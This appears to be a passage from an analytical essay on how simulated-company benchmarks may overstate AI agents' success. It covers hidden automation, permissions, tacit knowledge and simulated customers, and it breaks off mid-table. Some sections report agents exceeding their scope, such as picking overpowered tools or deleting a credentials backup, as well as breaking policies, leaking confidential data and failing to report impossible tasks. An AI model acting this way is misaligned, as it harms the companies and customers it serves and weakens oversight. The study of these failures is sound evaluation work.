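The closest evidence on how much an API helps comes from ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks that Rana and Ivanov built in Odoo and based on interviews with ten practitioners. Agents have to meet customers' orders from stock, suppliers or the factory, and some company policies appear only in notes on customer, supplier and product records.

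Rana and Ivanov ran the same tasks through three interfaces to Odoo. A coding agent used the API, a browser agent used the labelled buttons and fields on the web pages, and a third agent worked from screenshots and clicked on screen positions. In the success rates below, a task counts as solved if the agent got it right in at least one of five attempts.

| Interface | Claude Opus 4.7: tasks solved | Claude Opus 4.7: cost per task | GPT-5.5: cost per task |
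|---|---|---|---|
| API | 60.7% | $5.37 | $5.28 |
| Browser | 44.3% | $76.88 | $17.65 |
| Screenshots | 38.3% | $32.71 | $16.25 |

The interface also affected which model did best. GPT-5.5 beat Claude through the API, but Claude did better through the browser and through screenshots. A company whose software has no API could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on a simulation that offers only an API.

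Rana and Ivanov caution that they compared whole systems, so the 22-point difference between the API and screenshots does not isolate the effect of the API. The coding agent could also use a command line to write a program that worked out the cheapest plan, while the browser agent had only the browser. However, the software was a current version of Odoo, and a 1980s interface would probably cause more trouble.

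ERP-Bench is hard for agents even without old software. Across all interfaces, they obeyed every rule in 25.9% of trials and found the best plan in 17.4%. But the benchmark covers only one program, its instructions are more explicit than many real requests, and it leaves out negotiation and asking a person for help.

### Hidden automation

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden automation in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT problems, equipment and staff requests. The study used a free developer version filled with mock data, which had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows (longer automated processes). In one example, a single update led to 88 logged changes in four tables.

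Hidden workflows can cause an agent to fail. Suppose an agent is assigning two new pieces of equipment to an employee who has security clearance for both. The first assignment brings the employee's total above three, which triggers a workflow that lowers their clearance by one level. That change triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment the employee is no longer cleared for. The agent receives only messages that its assignments succeeded.

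Gupta and colleagues' test, WoW-bench, has 234 tasks, but the agent does a job in only 50 of them. In the others, a model predicts what an action will change, works out which action caused a change, or finds the broken rule in a recorded sequence. The 50 jobs come from ten templates with five variations each, and take 13 actions on average. Each job has constraints, such as never giving a user the same role as their manager. Gupta and colleagues ran the jobs once with ordinary tool responses and again with logs of every change to the relevant tables.

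| Model | Completed | Completed without breaking a constraint | The same, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

Checking only whether the agent reached its goal would have overstated how often it succeeded within the constraints by 18 to 32 points. Every model did better with the logs, but even Sonnet 4.5 failed 70% of the time. Some tasks could not be done within the constraints. The models were told to report such cases, but none recognised any of them.

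The 2–8% range does not estimate the success rate in a typical ServiceNow installation. Gupta and colleagues built every template around a constraint that automation could break, whereas many real updates have harmless side effects. The agents also had to follow the steps in the order given, even where a shorter route existed. GPT-5.1's 2% is one success in 50 jobs, and all four models date from 2025.

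The experiment also varied only whether agents could see the effects of automation, which ran in every condition. Measuring how much leaving out automation inflates scores would require running the same jobs with the workflows switched off. WoW-bench contains only one system, so it has no equivalent of the supplier who is closed in purchasing but active in finance.

### Permissions that are too narrow

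*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of narrow permissions by varying the restrictions on 12 agents while keeping the tasks the same. The agents ran on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, they had no administrator rights, could reach only approved websites and could write only to certain folders. Each agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

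Part of this loss was unavoidable, because the policy made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, so the restrictions would look almost harmless if judged by its success rate alone. The tasks were technical, and office permissions usually restrict access to records more than to folders or websites. Still, the results support the inflation argument's third premise, that the omitted feature lowers success.

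Restrictions in an office also mean an agent has to get other people to do things for it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in EntCollabBench, a company of 11 agents in six departments: IT, human resources, customer service, shared services, engineering and approvals. Each agent sees only the tools for its role, and the company's systems reject any call without a valid identity token. All 300 tasks involve at least two departments, and the agents have to work out which colleague to ask and what to tell them.

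The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62.0% of the tasks. On multi-stage operational tasks, it passed 78.3% of the stages but only 50.0% of the complete tasks. Strong models often did their own part correctly over 80% of the time, but small failures accumulate when agents depend on each other. If three agents in a row each succeed 80% of the time, independently, the whole chain succeeds 51% of the time. Agents also left out information that a colleague needed, or created duplicate records because they failed to find the existing ones.

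Yu and colleagues do not report a comparison in which one agent holds every permission, so we can't tell how much of the 38% failure rate comes from the restrictions. Their simulated company is also better organised than most real ones. Another agent always has the permission a task requires and can respond immediately, and the instruction contains all the details needed for operational work. In a real company, an employee who lacks a permission may wait days for someone to grant it, or find that nobody knows who can.

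### Permissions that are too broad

Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, the principle that each account should have only the access its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle to 1975 and explains that companies settled for granting access by role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. A clerk who needs one contract may therefore be able to open all of them.

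Independent figures on how much excess access employees have are hard to find. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines a related subject, the permissions that Microsoft and Google offer to programs. For Graph, the API for its office software, Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints, or points of access, and one that reaches 355. An administrator who relied on the scale could grant far more access than intended. These figures show how coarse the available permissions are, rather than how many unnecessary ones companies grant.

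Agents with more access than they need don't reliably restrain themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains and found that they commonly chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do. They did so more often after a tool had temporarily failed, which is roughly the situation of the agent that cannot set the payment block. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, only two of which were rubbish. Three of the four agents also deleted a backup of login credentials.

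Excess access can also expose data. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would refuse requests for another customer's personal details, internal sales figures or confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished prices. With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 2.9% of these requests. Explicit confidentiality guidelines raised refusals to between 1.7% and 62.9% when the agent had to answer a single message.

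Huang and colleagues conclude that confidentiality often reduces performance on useful work. With the confidentiality guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, but Llama 4 Maverick's score rose.

The models tested in CRMArena-Pro are now old, and the test covers only their judgement. The agents could query the confidential records, so only a refusal could keep the data from the customer. If a company instead gave a customer service agent access only to the records of the customer it is serving, the same model would have much less to leak. The figures are more relevant to companies that grant broad access and rely on written instructions to control it.

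### What a company can fix in advance

The inflation argument's fourth premise, that nothing in a real deployment offsets the omitted difficulty, may not hold for the supplier account. The company could build a connector, software that lets other programs use the old finance system, and include a command to block payments. It could create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, with permission to set blocks but not to delete records. It could also make the purchasing system return "awaiting approval" instead of "success". The agent's job would then be almost as easy as in the clean simulation.

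The experiments suggest that such work can improve results. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of ERP-Bench's tasks through the API and 38.3% from screenshots, although the command line accounts for some of the difference. With the logs, Sonnet 4.5 completed 30% of WoW-bench's tasks without violating constraints, up from 4%, but its cost per task doubled to $3.60. A real company might hesitate to provide full logs, which Gupta and colleagues note are expensive and often require privileged access.

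Permissions may be easier to get right for agents than for people. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which rights the agent needs and grant only those. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* finds this feasible, but only as precise as the available permissions allow. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* finds that roughly 30% to 33% of Microsoft Graph tasks have no single smallest sufficient permission, because several qualify and each allows something the others do not.

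These fixes cost about the same whether the agent uses them once or a thousand times. A company that closes hundreds of supplier accounts a year has good reason to build the connector, but it is unlikely to build one for a request that comes up every other year. Simulated scores are therefore probably most inflated for rare, varied work that crosses several systems. The slow pace of federal modernisation suggests that even useful fixes may not get built, although a connector is a much smaller project than replacing a system.

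The quickest way to stop an agent from being blocked by missing permissions is to give its service account access to everything. This makes the company more like TheAgentCompany and may well raise the agent's success rate towards its simulated score, but it may also increase the damage the agent can do.

### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent with narrow permissions completes 60 of 100 tasks and does something harmful in 1, while with broad permissions it completes 75 and does something harmful in 6. Broad permissions give the higher success rate. But if each completed task is worth b to the company and each harmful act costs it c, narrow permissions yield 60b − c and broad permissions yield 75b − 6c. Narrow permissions are therefore better whenever c is more than three times b. Deleting a supplier's payment history could easily cost more than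 three routine account closures are worth.

Some tests count policy violations. In *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), agents work on websites under company policies, such as getting a user's consent before certain actions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites a completion rate of 24.3% for agents on this benchmark, which falls to 15.0% when only runs that obeyed every policy count. This means over a third of the completed runs broke at least one policy. These agents are old, but current ones could have the same problem, and a plain success rate wouldn't show it.

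*CRM-Agent-Bench*, a newer test from Salesforce, the maker of CRMArena-Pro, checks whether an agent takes forbidden actions, changes protected records or uses other people's identifiers. It also checks the final state of the records. In one run, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply was acceptable, and it had used the right tools in the right order. The only sign of the mistake was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

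Of the 555 tasks, 165 include an explicit prohibition. Sixteen agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of their attempts at these tasks, but passed every check in only 66.8%. In almost a quarter of these attempts, the agent broke no prohibition but failed another check. A compliance rate can be as misleading as a success rate, because an agent that did nothing would score 100%.

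## Tacit knowledge: what the company knows but has not written down

With the right access, an agent could look up the approval rule that reopened the supplier's account. Other rules are not in any system, and new staff learn them from the people who follow them. This is tacit knowledge, which experienced staff use but have not written down or cannot write down.

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), uses cycling and swimming as examples. Someone who can ride a bicycle usually cannot explain how they keep their balance.

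The sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe if they made the effort. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book, explains that it stays tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, which Collins thinks science could in principle make explicit. Collective tacit knowledge depends on taking part in a society, and he sees no way to make it explicit given what we know now. For instance, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how much the finished product may vary takes collective knowledge.

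Office work involves little somatic knowledge but plenty of the other two kinds. Both differ from knowledge that somebody has written down where nobody can find it.

| Knowledge | Invented example | What would help an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written but hard to find | A refund limit on page 40 of an old policy | Better search |
| Unwritten, though someone could write it | Which of two orders tables the finance team trusts | A colleague to ask, or records that reveal the answer |
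| Impossible to write down in full | How firmly to chase a valued customer for payment | A person's judgement, or perhaps long experience |

An agent may find the right document and still be unable to use it. One version of τ-bench is set in a bank with about 700 policy documents. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026; not the first MUSE paper, which has the same title) reports that the best models solve only about 40% of the bank tasks even when the necessary documents are already in their instructions. So an agent that fails in an unfamiliar company may not be missing any tacit knowledge.

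### How much people rely on asking

Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues interviewed 35 data analysts for *Enterprise Data Analysis and Visualization* (2012). The analysts worked at 25 organisations, ranging from start-ups with fewer than ten employees to corporations with tens of thousands. Seventeen of them spent a great deal of time finding the right data. Documentation was often poor, so they asked database administrators and other colleagues. One analyst, who worked with an out-of-date wiki, said "the best thing you can learn working here is whom to ask".

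Even after the analysts found the data, they had to work out what it meant. They described at least 16 cases where a field contained codes they had to look up elsewhere. One company stored its users' job titles in four columns that often conflicted, and no documentation explained which one was current.

The interviews also suggest why so much stays unwritten. Twenty-five of the analysts regarded their intermediate data and code as throwaway work and rarely documented it. One said he had no way to tell colleagues which correlations he had already looked for and not found.

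Kandel and colleagues recruited analysts through their own contacts, mostly in Northern California, to map the analysts' problems rather than measure how common those problems were. The interviews are also 14 years old. They are good evidence that real companies depend on unwritten knowledge, but they don't show what share of tasks requires it. Most of what the analysts lacked was relational, since the right colleague could have supplied it in a sentence or two.

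### The clerk who knows about March

A simulated company contains only what its designers put there. To hide an unwritten rule in it, they first have to state the rule to themselves, then build it into the simulation and leave enough evidence for an agent to find it by searching.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) simulates companies in which a description of a database table has spread in pieces among employees. An agent recovered 94.9% of the description by questioning them. This is an impressive result for gathering scattered information, but the "tacit" knowledge had already been written out in full before the agent questioned anyone.

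A clerk who has sent out a manufacturer's invoices for twenty years might know that one customer renumbers its purchase orders at the end of each February, and that its system rejects any invoice with an old number. Every year she phones for the new number before sending the March invoice. She has never mentioned this because nobody has asked. If an agent takes over when she retires, it will send the March invoice with the old number, and the manufacturer won't get paid.

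If the designers of a simulation add nothing else, the agent's failure is weak evidence of its ability, because no agent could have known the rule. To make the rule learnable, they could put rejected invoices from earlier years in the files, or include a simulated clerk who explains the problem when asked. They could also let the customer reject the invoice, inform the agent, and run the simulation until the following March. The agent also needs a reason to look, but an instruction to "check for anything unusual about this customer" would give away most of what the clerk knew.

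In a real company, old invoices alone might not be enough to identify the real pattern. Say the company has 500 customers, and 10% of its monthly invoices need correcting for ordinary, unrelated reasons. The chance that a particular customer's invoice is wrong in the same month three years running is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. There are 500 × 12 = 6,000 combinations of customer and month, so an agent that searches the records will find about six that show this pattern by accident, along with the real one. The clerk can tell which one is real because she knows about the renumbering.

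When designers plant one pattern in otherwise tidy records, they leave out the false patterns that real records contain, which makes the rule easier to find and inflates scores. A simulation can also make the rule harder to find, because a real company may contain evidence that no designer would think to invent, such as a note on the clerk's calendar or an old complaint from the customer.

### An unwritten rule in Argo-Bench

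One task in Argo-Bench, the simulated food delivery platform, shows that agents can sometimes work out a rule that no document states. The agent has to publish a marketing dashboard showing whether each discount offer paid for itself, compared with customers who received the same notification without a coupon. The dashboard must separate results for members and non-members of the platform's membership programme, so the agent has to work out who was a member when each offer went out.

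The contract dates are misleading about when benefits end. When a member's card is declined, the member keeps the benefits for seven days and then loses them, but the contract stays on record until it is cancelled weeks later. Someone whose card fails on 1 March stops receiving benefits on 8 March, though the contract may look active for the rest of the month.

Tomitsuka and colleagues found that 24 of the failing runs had determined membership from the contract dates. Seven of these got every other figure right to within a few dollars. Only three runs passed, one each by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. All three replayed the billing history to reconstruct who was a member at each point, then checked the result against the orders that had received a member benefit. Opus 5.5 worked out the seven days from those orders. GPT-6.1 Sol first used the contract dates, but started over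 after finding 1,057 orders that should have had a benefit under that rule and didn't.

The successful agents treated their definition of a member as a guess and tested it against a record of what the platform had done. The same method could recover many other unwritten rules, if the company applies them consistently and often enough to leave a clear pattern.

The task is still far easier than learning what the clerk knew. The simulator applies the seven-day rule without exceptions, whereas a real support team might give a loyal customer ten days. Because Argo-Bench's tables all agree, GPT-6.1 Sol could safely conclude that its own rule caused the 1,057 mismatches. The designers also made sure that every task can be solved using only the warehouse, which isn't guaranteed in a real company. However, the agents had no billing manager to ask, while an analyst in a real company might have settled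 the question with one message.

### Company rules that models do not expect

Designers can include more of what a profession knows by working with people who practise it. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) did this for UNDERWRITE, the simulated insurer in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*. Its agent assists an underwriter, who decides which businesses to insure and on what terms. The insurer has nine database tables and written guidelines with its own invented rules, such as which kinds of business it will cover. Some tools return overlapping information, and the agent has to work out from their descriptions which one to use. GPT-4.1 plays the underwriter, who answers questions but gives at most two facts about the applicant at a time.

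One of the six task types is deciding whether an applicant counts as a small business. The threshold depends on the applicant's industry code from the 2012 edition of a classification, but the agent has direct access only to the 2022 codes. It has to convert the code using two other tables, find out whether the threshold applies to employees or revenue, and ask the underwriter for the missing figure.

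Chartered underwriters reviewed the tasks, the invented applicants and the whole system. They accepted 55% of the first tasks as realistic, and 88% after revisions. They pointed out that the same task could make sense for one applicant and not for another, which the designers had not anticipated. This seems to be relational knowledge that the experts volunteered only after seeing examples.

On 300 tasks, the 13 models gave correct answers between 30% and about 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, with a score that Dsouza and colleagues report as 88.3% in one place and 90.3% in another. Correctness fell by roughly 20% when a task counted only if the model got it right in every trial, with up to four trials per task.

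To test the effect of the insurer's own rules, the team asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without access to the company's resources, to rate how surprising each correct answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost every time on the least surprising answers but only 66% of the time on the most surprising. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell much less, from 92% to 88%. In tasks about which insurance to recommend, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano responded 58% to 66% of the time with products that the company did not sell, all of them common elsewhere in the industry.

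So models, especially weaker ones, tend to fall back on industry norms when a company does things differently. The size of the effect is uncertain because surprising answers may also require more steps, and the two models' ratings agreed only modestly. UNDERWRITE's rules are also proprietary but not tacit, so an agent can find what it needs by reading the guidelines carefully. The best model of 2025 was already nearly as accurate on surprising answers as on expected ones.

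Failures of common sense shouldn't count as evidence about tacit knowledge. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated retailer of computer parts, where the strongest ones failed mainly on inferences that went beyond their instructions. GPT-5, for example, did not recognise a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived. Anyone could have made that inference without having worked at the company.

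### Learning on the job

A deployed agent need not remain a newcomer. If notes can replace the knowledge it lacks, the inflation argument's fourth premise fails.

Several experiments from 2026 measure how much notes help. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 40 questions about a database without explaining how its tables connected or what its codes meant. After each question, a second agent saw the grade and updated a store of notes. Tablan and colleagues ran each bank task four times. After a failure, they gave the agent the correct sequence of actions to turn into a note. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) extracted procedures from past runs of customer and employee support tasks, then tested the procedures on different tasks.

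*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied unwritten rules in real software projects, which avoids the problem of designers inventing the rules. The agent practised by rewriting existing functions without seeing the originals. It then compared how its versions and the originals behaved, and took notes on the differences. It was later tested on other functions from the same projects.

| Experiment | Source of the notes | Success without notes | Success with notes |
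|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Earlier questions on the same database, with grades | 39% | 70% |
| Tablan and colleagues (Claude Sonnet 5) | Corrections on the same tasks | 24.8% | 39.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues (DeepSeek-V3.2) | Practice in the same project | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| Kang and colleagues, best notes | Other support tasks, with outcomes | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Kang and colleagues, same type of notes | The same runs, without outcomes | 48.9% | 49.9% |

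Notes helped most when later tasks depended on the same hidden facts as earlier ones. In Suresh and colleagues' database, once an agent has worked out how two tables connect, it can use that for every later question. Support tasks vary more, and the best notes added only 3.8 points. When the system that wrote the notes had no information about which runs had succeeded, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. This matters because companies often don't know straight away whether an agent did a job correctly. The manufacturer might not discover the March problem until the payment is a month overdue.

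The bank result is weaker than it looks. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company and were testing its memory system, and the agent repeated the same tasks after receiving the answers. Even so, when the agent used Mistral Large, corrections led to at least one success on only 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without them.

The software experiment comes closest to testing unwritten knowledge. In one task, an agent wrote a function to set up a language model for a document search system. The function ran without errors but failed every test. One reason was that the agent had not entered the model in a shared register, so other parts of the project that looked for it there silently used a default model instead. The agent never searched for a rule about registering models because nothing suggested that one existed. Giving the agent all the code its solution depended on improved its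 success rate by only about a fifth, to roughly 23%, and its own written summaries added little more.

Practice worked better because it exposed mistakes the agent would not have noticed by reading. This supports the inflation argument's third premise, that missing knowledge lowers success, but this kind of practice is hard to set up in an office. A programmer can run the original function and compare the results, whereas the manufacturer has no program that reproduces its clerk's decisions. Jiang and colleagues' system could put these rules into notes, so most of them are relational in Collins's sense. None of these experiments tests whether agents can acquire collective knowledge.

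People can also write the notes. In *SkillsBench* (2026), short procedural guides written by people raised success by an average of 16.6 points across 87 tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on such guides, reports that in an earlier version of that test, guides the models wrote for themselves lowered success by 1.3 points, and exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9. Some of the benefit comes from material other than company knowledge, such as the ready-made programs and tips on using the tools in the guides for *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment work.

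To write good guides, someone must first get the knowledge from the experts. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) points out that this takes so much time and labour that organisations can do it for only a small part of their expertise, and proposes having language models infer the knowledge from experts' past decisions instead.

An agent's own notes may still be enough for routine work on unfamiliar software. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents that kept notes completed more tasks on all three business systems tested. The gain was largest on ERPNext, the least common of the three, and small on GitLab, which models' built-in knowledge already covers well. Leaving out tacit knowledge therefore probably inflates scores less for frequent tasks with quick feedback than for yearly jobs like the March invoice.

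Notes also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) examines agents using a system that has changed since they learned it. Agents that had themselves done an earlier task on the old version succeeded 46% of the time on the new one. Others received a researcher-written history of the earlier task, in which the agent checked that its change had been saved. These agents copied the check and succeeded 88% of the time. A simulated company that gives its agents tidy, hand-written experience could therefore make learning on the job look much safer than it is.

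## Colleagues, customers and organisational politics

In a real company, an agent can learn some unwritten rules only by asking someone, and that person may be busy, confused or better off saying nothing. In most simulated companies, a language model plays that person, with a job title and some facts to pass on. It answers immediately and is given no reason to withhold anything.

A simulated colleague or customer can differ from a real person in conduct, interests and power. Real people send three-word replies, leave messages unanswered for days, misread questions and get annoyed, even when they want the same thing as the agent. Often they want something different. A sales manager, for example, may prefer that the finance department learn about a discount after the customer has signed. Some people also have the power to approve or block a decision that others can only argue about. The evidence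 on conduct is fairly good, because researchers have replaced simulated customers with people and compared the results. There is much less evidence on interests and power.

### The firm as a coalition

James March argued in *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962) that the members of a firm bargain over its goals. He and Richard Cyert developed the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a firm as having several goals at once that change with circumstances. On this view, it is normal for a sales department to want low prices while finance wants high margins. An agent told to "update the price list" is working for whoever gave the instruction, and other people in the company may have reasons to resist the change.

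Few well-known AI tests simulate organisational politics or make the agent depend on what colleagues know. For *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the papers behind 522 prominent tests and record which features of organisations each test included. In 44 of the tests, the parties had conflicting interests or faced rewards and penalties, but only 7 of those papers described a task that required the agent to negotiate or bring others into agreement. Only 4 of the 522 tests included colleagues who knew something the agent needed.

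Many of the 522 tests were not meant to represent a company, and a paper may omit some of what its test contains. Even so, based on the counts, high scores on the best-known tests seem to be weak evidence of how agents cope with office politics. TheAgentCompany is a partial exception, since in one task the agent has to persuade a simulated colleague to reduce a request.

### When people play the customers

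Two studies used τ-bench, a customer service test, to measure what changes when real people take the place of simulated customers. The customer follows written instructions, for example to return an air purifier, and the agent must handle the request under the company's rules. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 airline and retail tasks. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every run. The simulated customers wrote longer and more polite messages than the people did.

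| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different plan | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more information at the start and to blame the agent less when something went wrong. In the air purifier task, GPT-4o finished in three turns as the customer, while the human customer took eight, giving each detail only when the agent asked for it.

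To summarise the differences, Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four compare customers' behaviour: their writing style and how they give out information, seek clarification and react to errors. The fifth compares the ratings that people and models gave the same conversations, and the sixth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty.

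Each behaviour score averages several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H).

For politeness, GPT-4o therefore scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. A simulator that matched people exactly would score 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while comparisons between three separate groups of people who did the tasks gave 92.7. DeepSeek fell furthest short in writing style, where it scored 45.1 against 87.4 for people. But the index does not measure how hard a customer is to serve. One of its measures is how often customers use dashes, so a simulator could raise its score by changing its punctuation, which would make no difference to the agent.

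The success rates are more direct evidence of inflation. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those four models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a simulator that lowers an agent's score isn't necessarily more realistic.

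It did not help either to ask a simulator to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

These success rates come from τ-bench's grader, whose results often differed from the customers' judgements. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulator therefore doesn't mean that 14% more customers would have been satisfied.

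### Easy tasks, hard tasks and different speakers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested whether an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, the success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If a test's builders upgraded the simulated customer after testing one agent, the next agent could score almost nine points higher without being any better.

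The comparison with people used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. A task's level was the number of times it succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and the comparison included three tasks at each level from zero to five. The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States as customers, the agent completed 45.2%.

This modest overall difference combines larger differences in opposite directions. With people, the agent completed 30.8% of the hardest tasks, which had never succeeded in simulation, but only 39.0% of tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

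Chance may explain some of the improvement on the hardest tasks. If an agent completes a task 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row (0.9⁵). The agent was probably unlucky on some tasks in the lowest group, and would have done better on them in new runs even with a simulated customer. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent completed about 68% of all the retail tasks, so new runs would probably move that group up towards the average. The evidence is therefore stronger for the overestimate on moderately difficult tasks than for the underestimate on hard ones, although each level contains only three tasks.

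The size of the gap also depended on who the customers were.

| Who played the customer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% |
| White US speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% |
| Black US speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| Participants in India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% |
| Participants in Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% |
| Participants in Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% |

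The simulated average was almost exactly right for the first group of people but more than ten points too high for the second. The difference between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A company can't correct the error in its simulated customers by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the right correction depends on who its real customers are.

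Both studies find that simulated customers are too polite and usually make agents look better on average, but they differ on the size and consistency of the effect. Most of Zhou and colleagues' general-purpose simulators raised the overall success rate, in one case by 14 points. Seshadri and colleagues found an average difference of about 5 points, and on the hardest tasks simulated customers made agents look worse. Zhou and colleagues' measure of the gap at each level of difficulty doesn't include its direction, so it can't show whether the same reversal occurred in their study.

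How the studies treated careless participants may also matter. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether people had played their parts properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the human participants may have misread their instructions. One task gives the customer a card with $1,131 of credit, an order that costs more than that, and four requests to try in turn until one works. Real customers don't have to learn their own wishes from a paragraph of text, so role-play may make people look harder to serve than they are. But real customers may also have less definite wishes than the ones in the instructions.

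### Which habits cause failures

To find out which human habits cause the trouble, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, gave simulated customers one bad habit at a time on the same tasks. Comparing people with simulators does not show this. A separate check made sure that the customer eventually supplied all the necessary information. The table gives success rates on τ-bench for the two strongest of the five models tested.

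| Customer's behaviour | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Very short or unfinished messages | 45.4% | 39.3% |
| Impatient | 45.1% | 37.6% |
| Asks for services the agent can't provide | 41.7% | 36.8% |
| Digresses | 39.5% | 32.3% |

Brevity is one of the clearest differences between people and simulators, but it had little effect on success here. Digression did the most harm of any single trait, cutting success rates by a relative 29.1% on average across all five models and both tests. Combinations of traits did more harm. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on τ-bench fell to 33.8% when customers were both impatient and prone to digress.

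The experiment supports the inflation argument's third premise, that the omitted feature lowers success, at least for small models from 2025. But its customers may be unusually demanding. They complained whenever the agent ignored a digression, and agents had only 30 steps to finish. Agents can also learn to handle difficult customers. When Shim and colleagues trained a small model only on conversations with cooperative customers, it averaged 78.8% across the five kinds of behaviour. Adding difficult customers to the training raised this to 86.9%.

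None of these experiments involves competing interests. The participants in both τ-bench studies followed instructions and lost nothing if the request failed. Even a real customer who wants a refund usually wants the agent to succeed, but a co-worker may have a budget, a reputation or a job at stake and be better off if the agent fails.

### Two department heads and a budget

Suppose a finance director asks an agent to collect next year's budget requests from the heads of sales and engineering by Friday. In a cooperative simulation, the agent messages both heads, each replies with a figure, the agent adds the two figures, and a grader checks the total.

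Now suppose the two departments share $10 million and each head wants as much of it as possible. Whoever submits second can see the first request and write a stronger case against it. If neither submits by Friday, each department keeps last year's budget of $5 million. The invented amounts below show what each department gets in millions of dollars, with sales first.

| | Engineering submits | Engineering waits |
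|---|---|---|
| Sales submits | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
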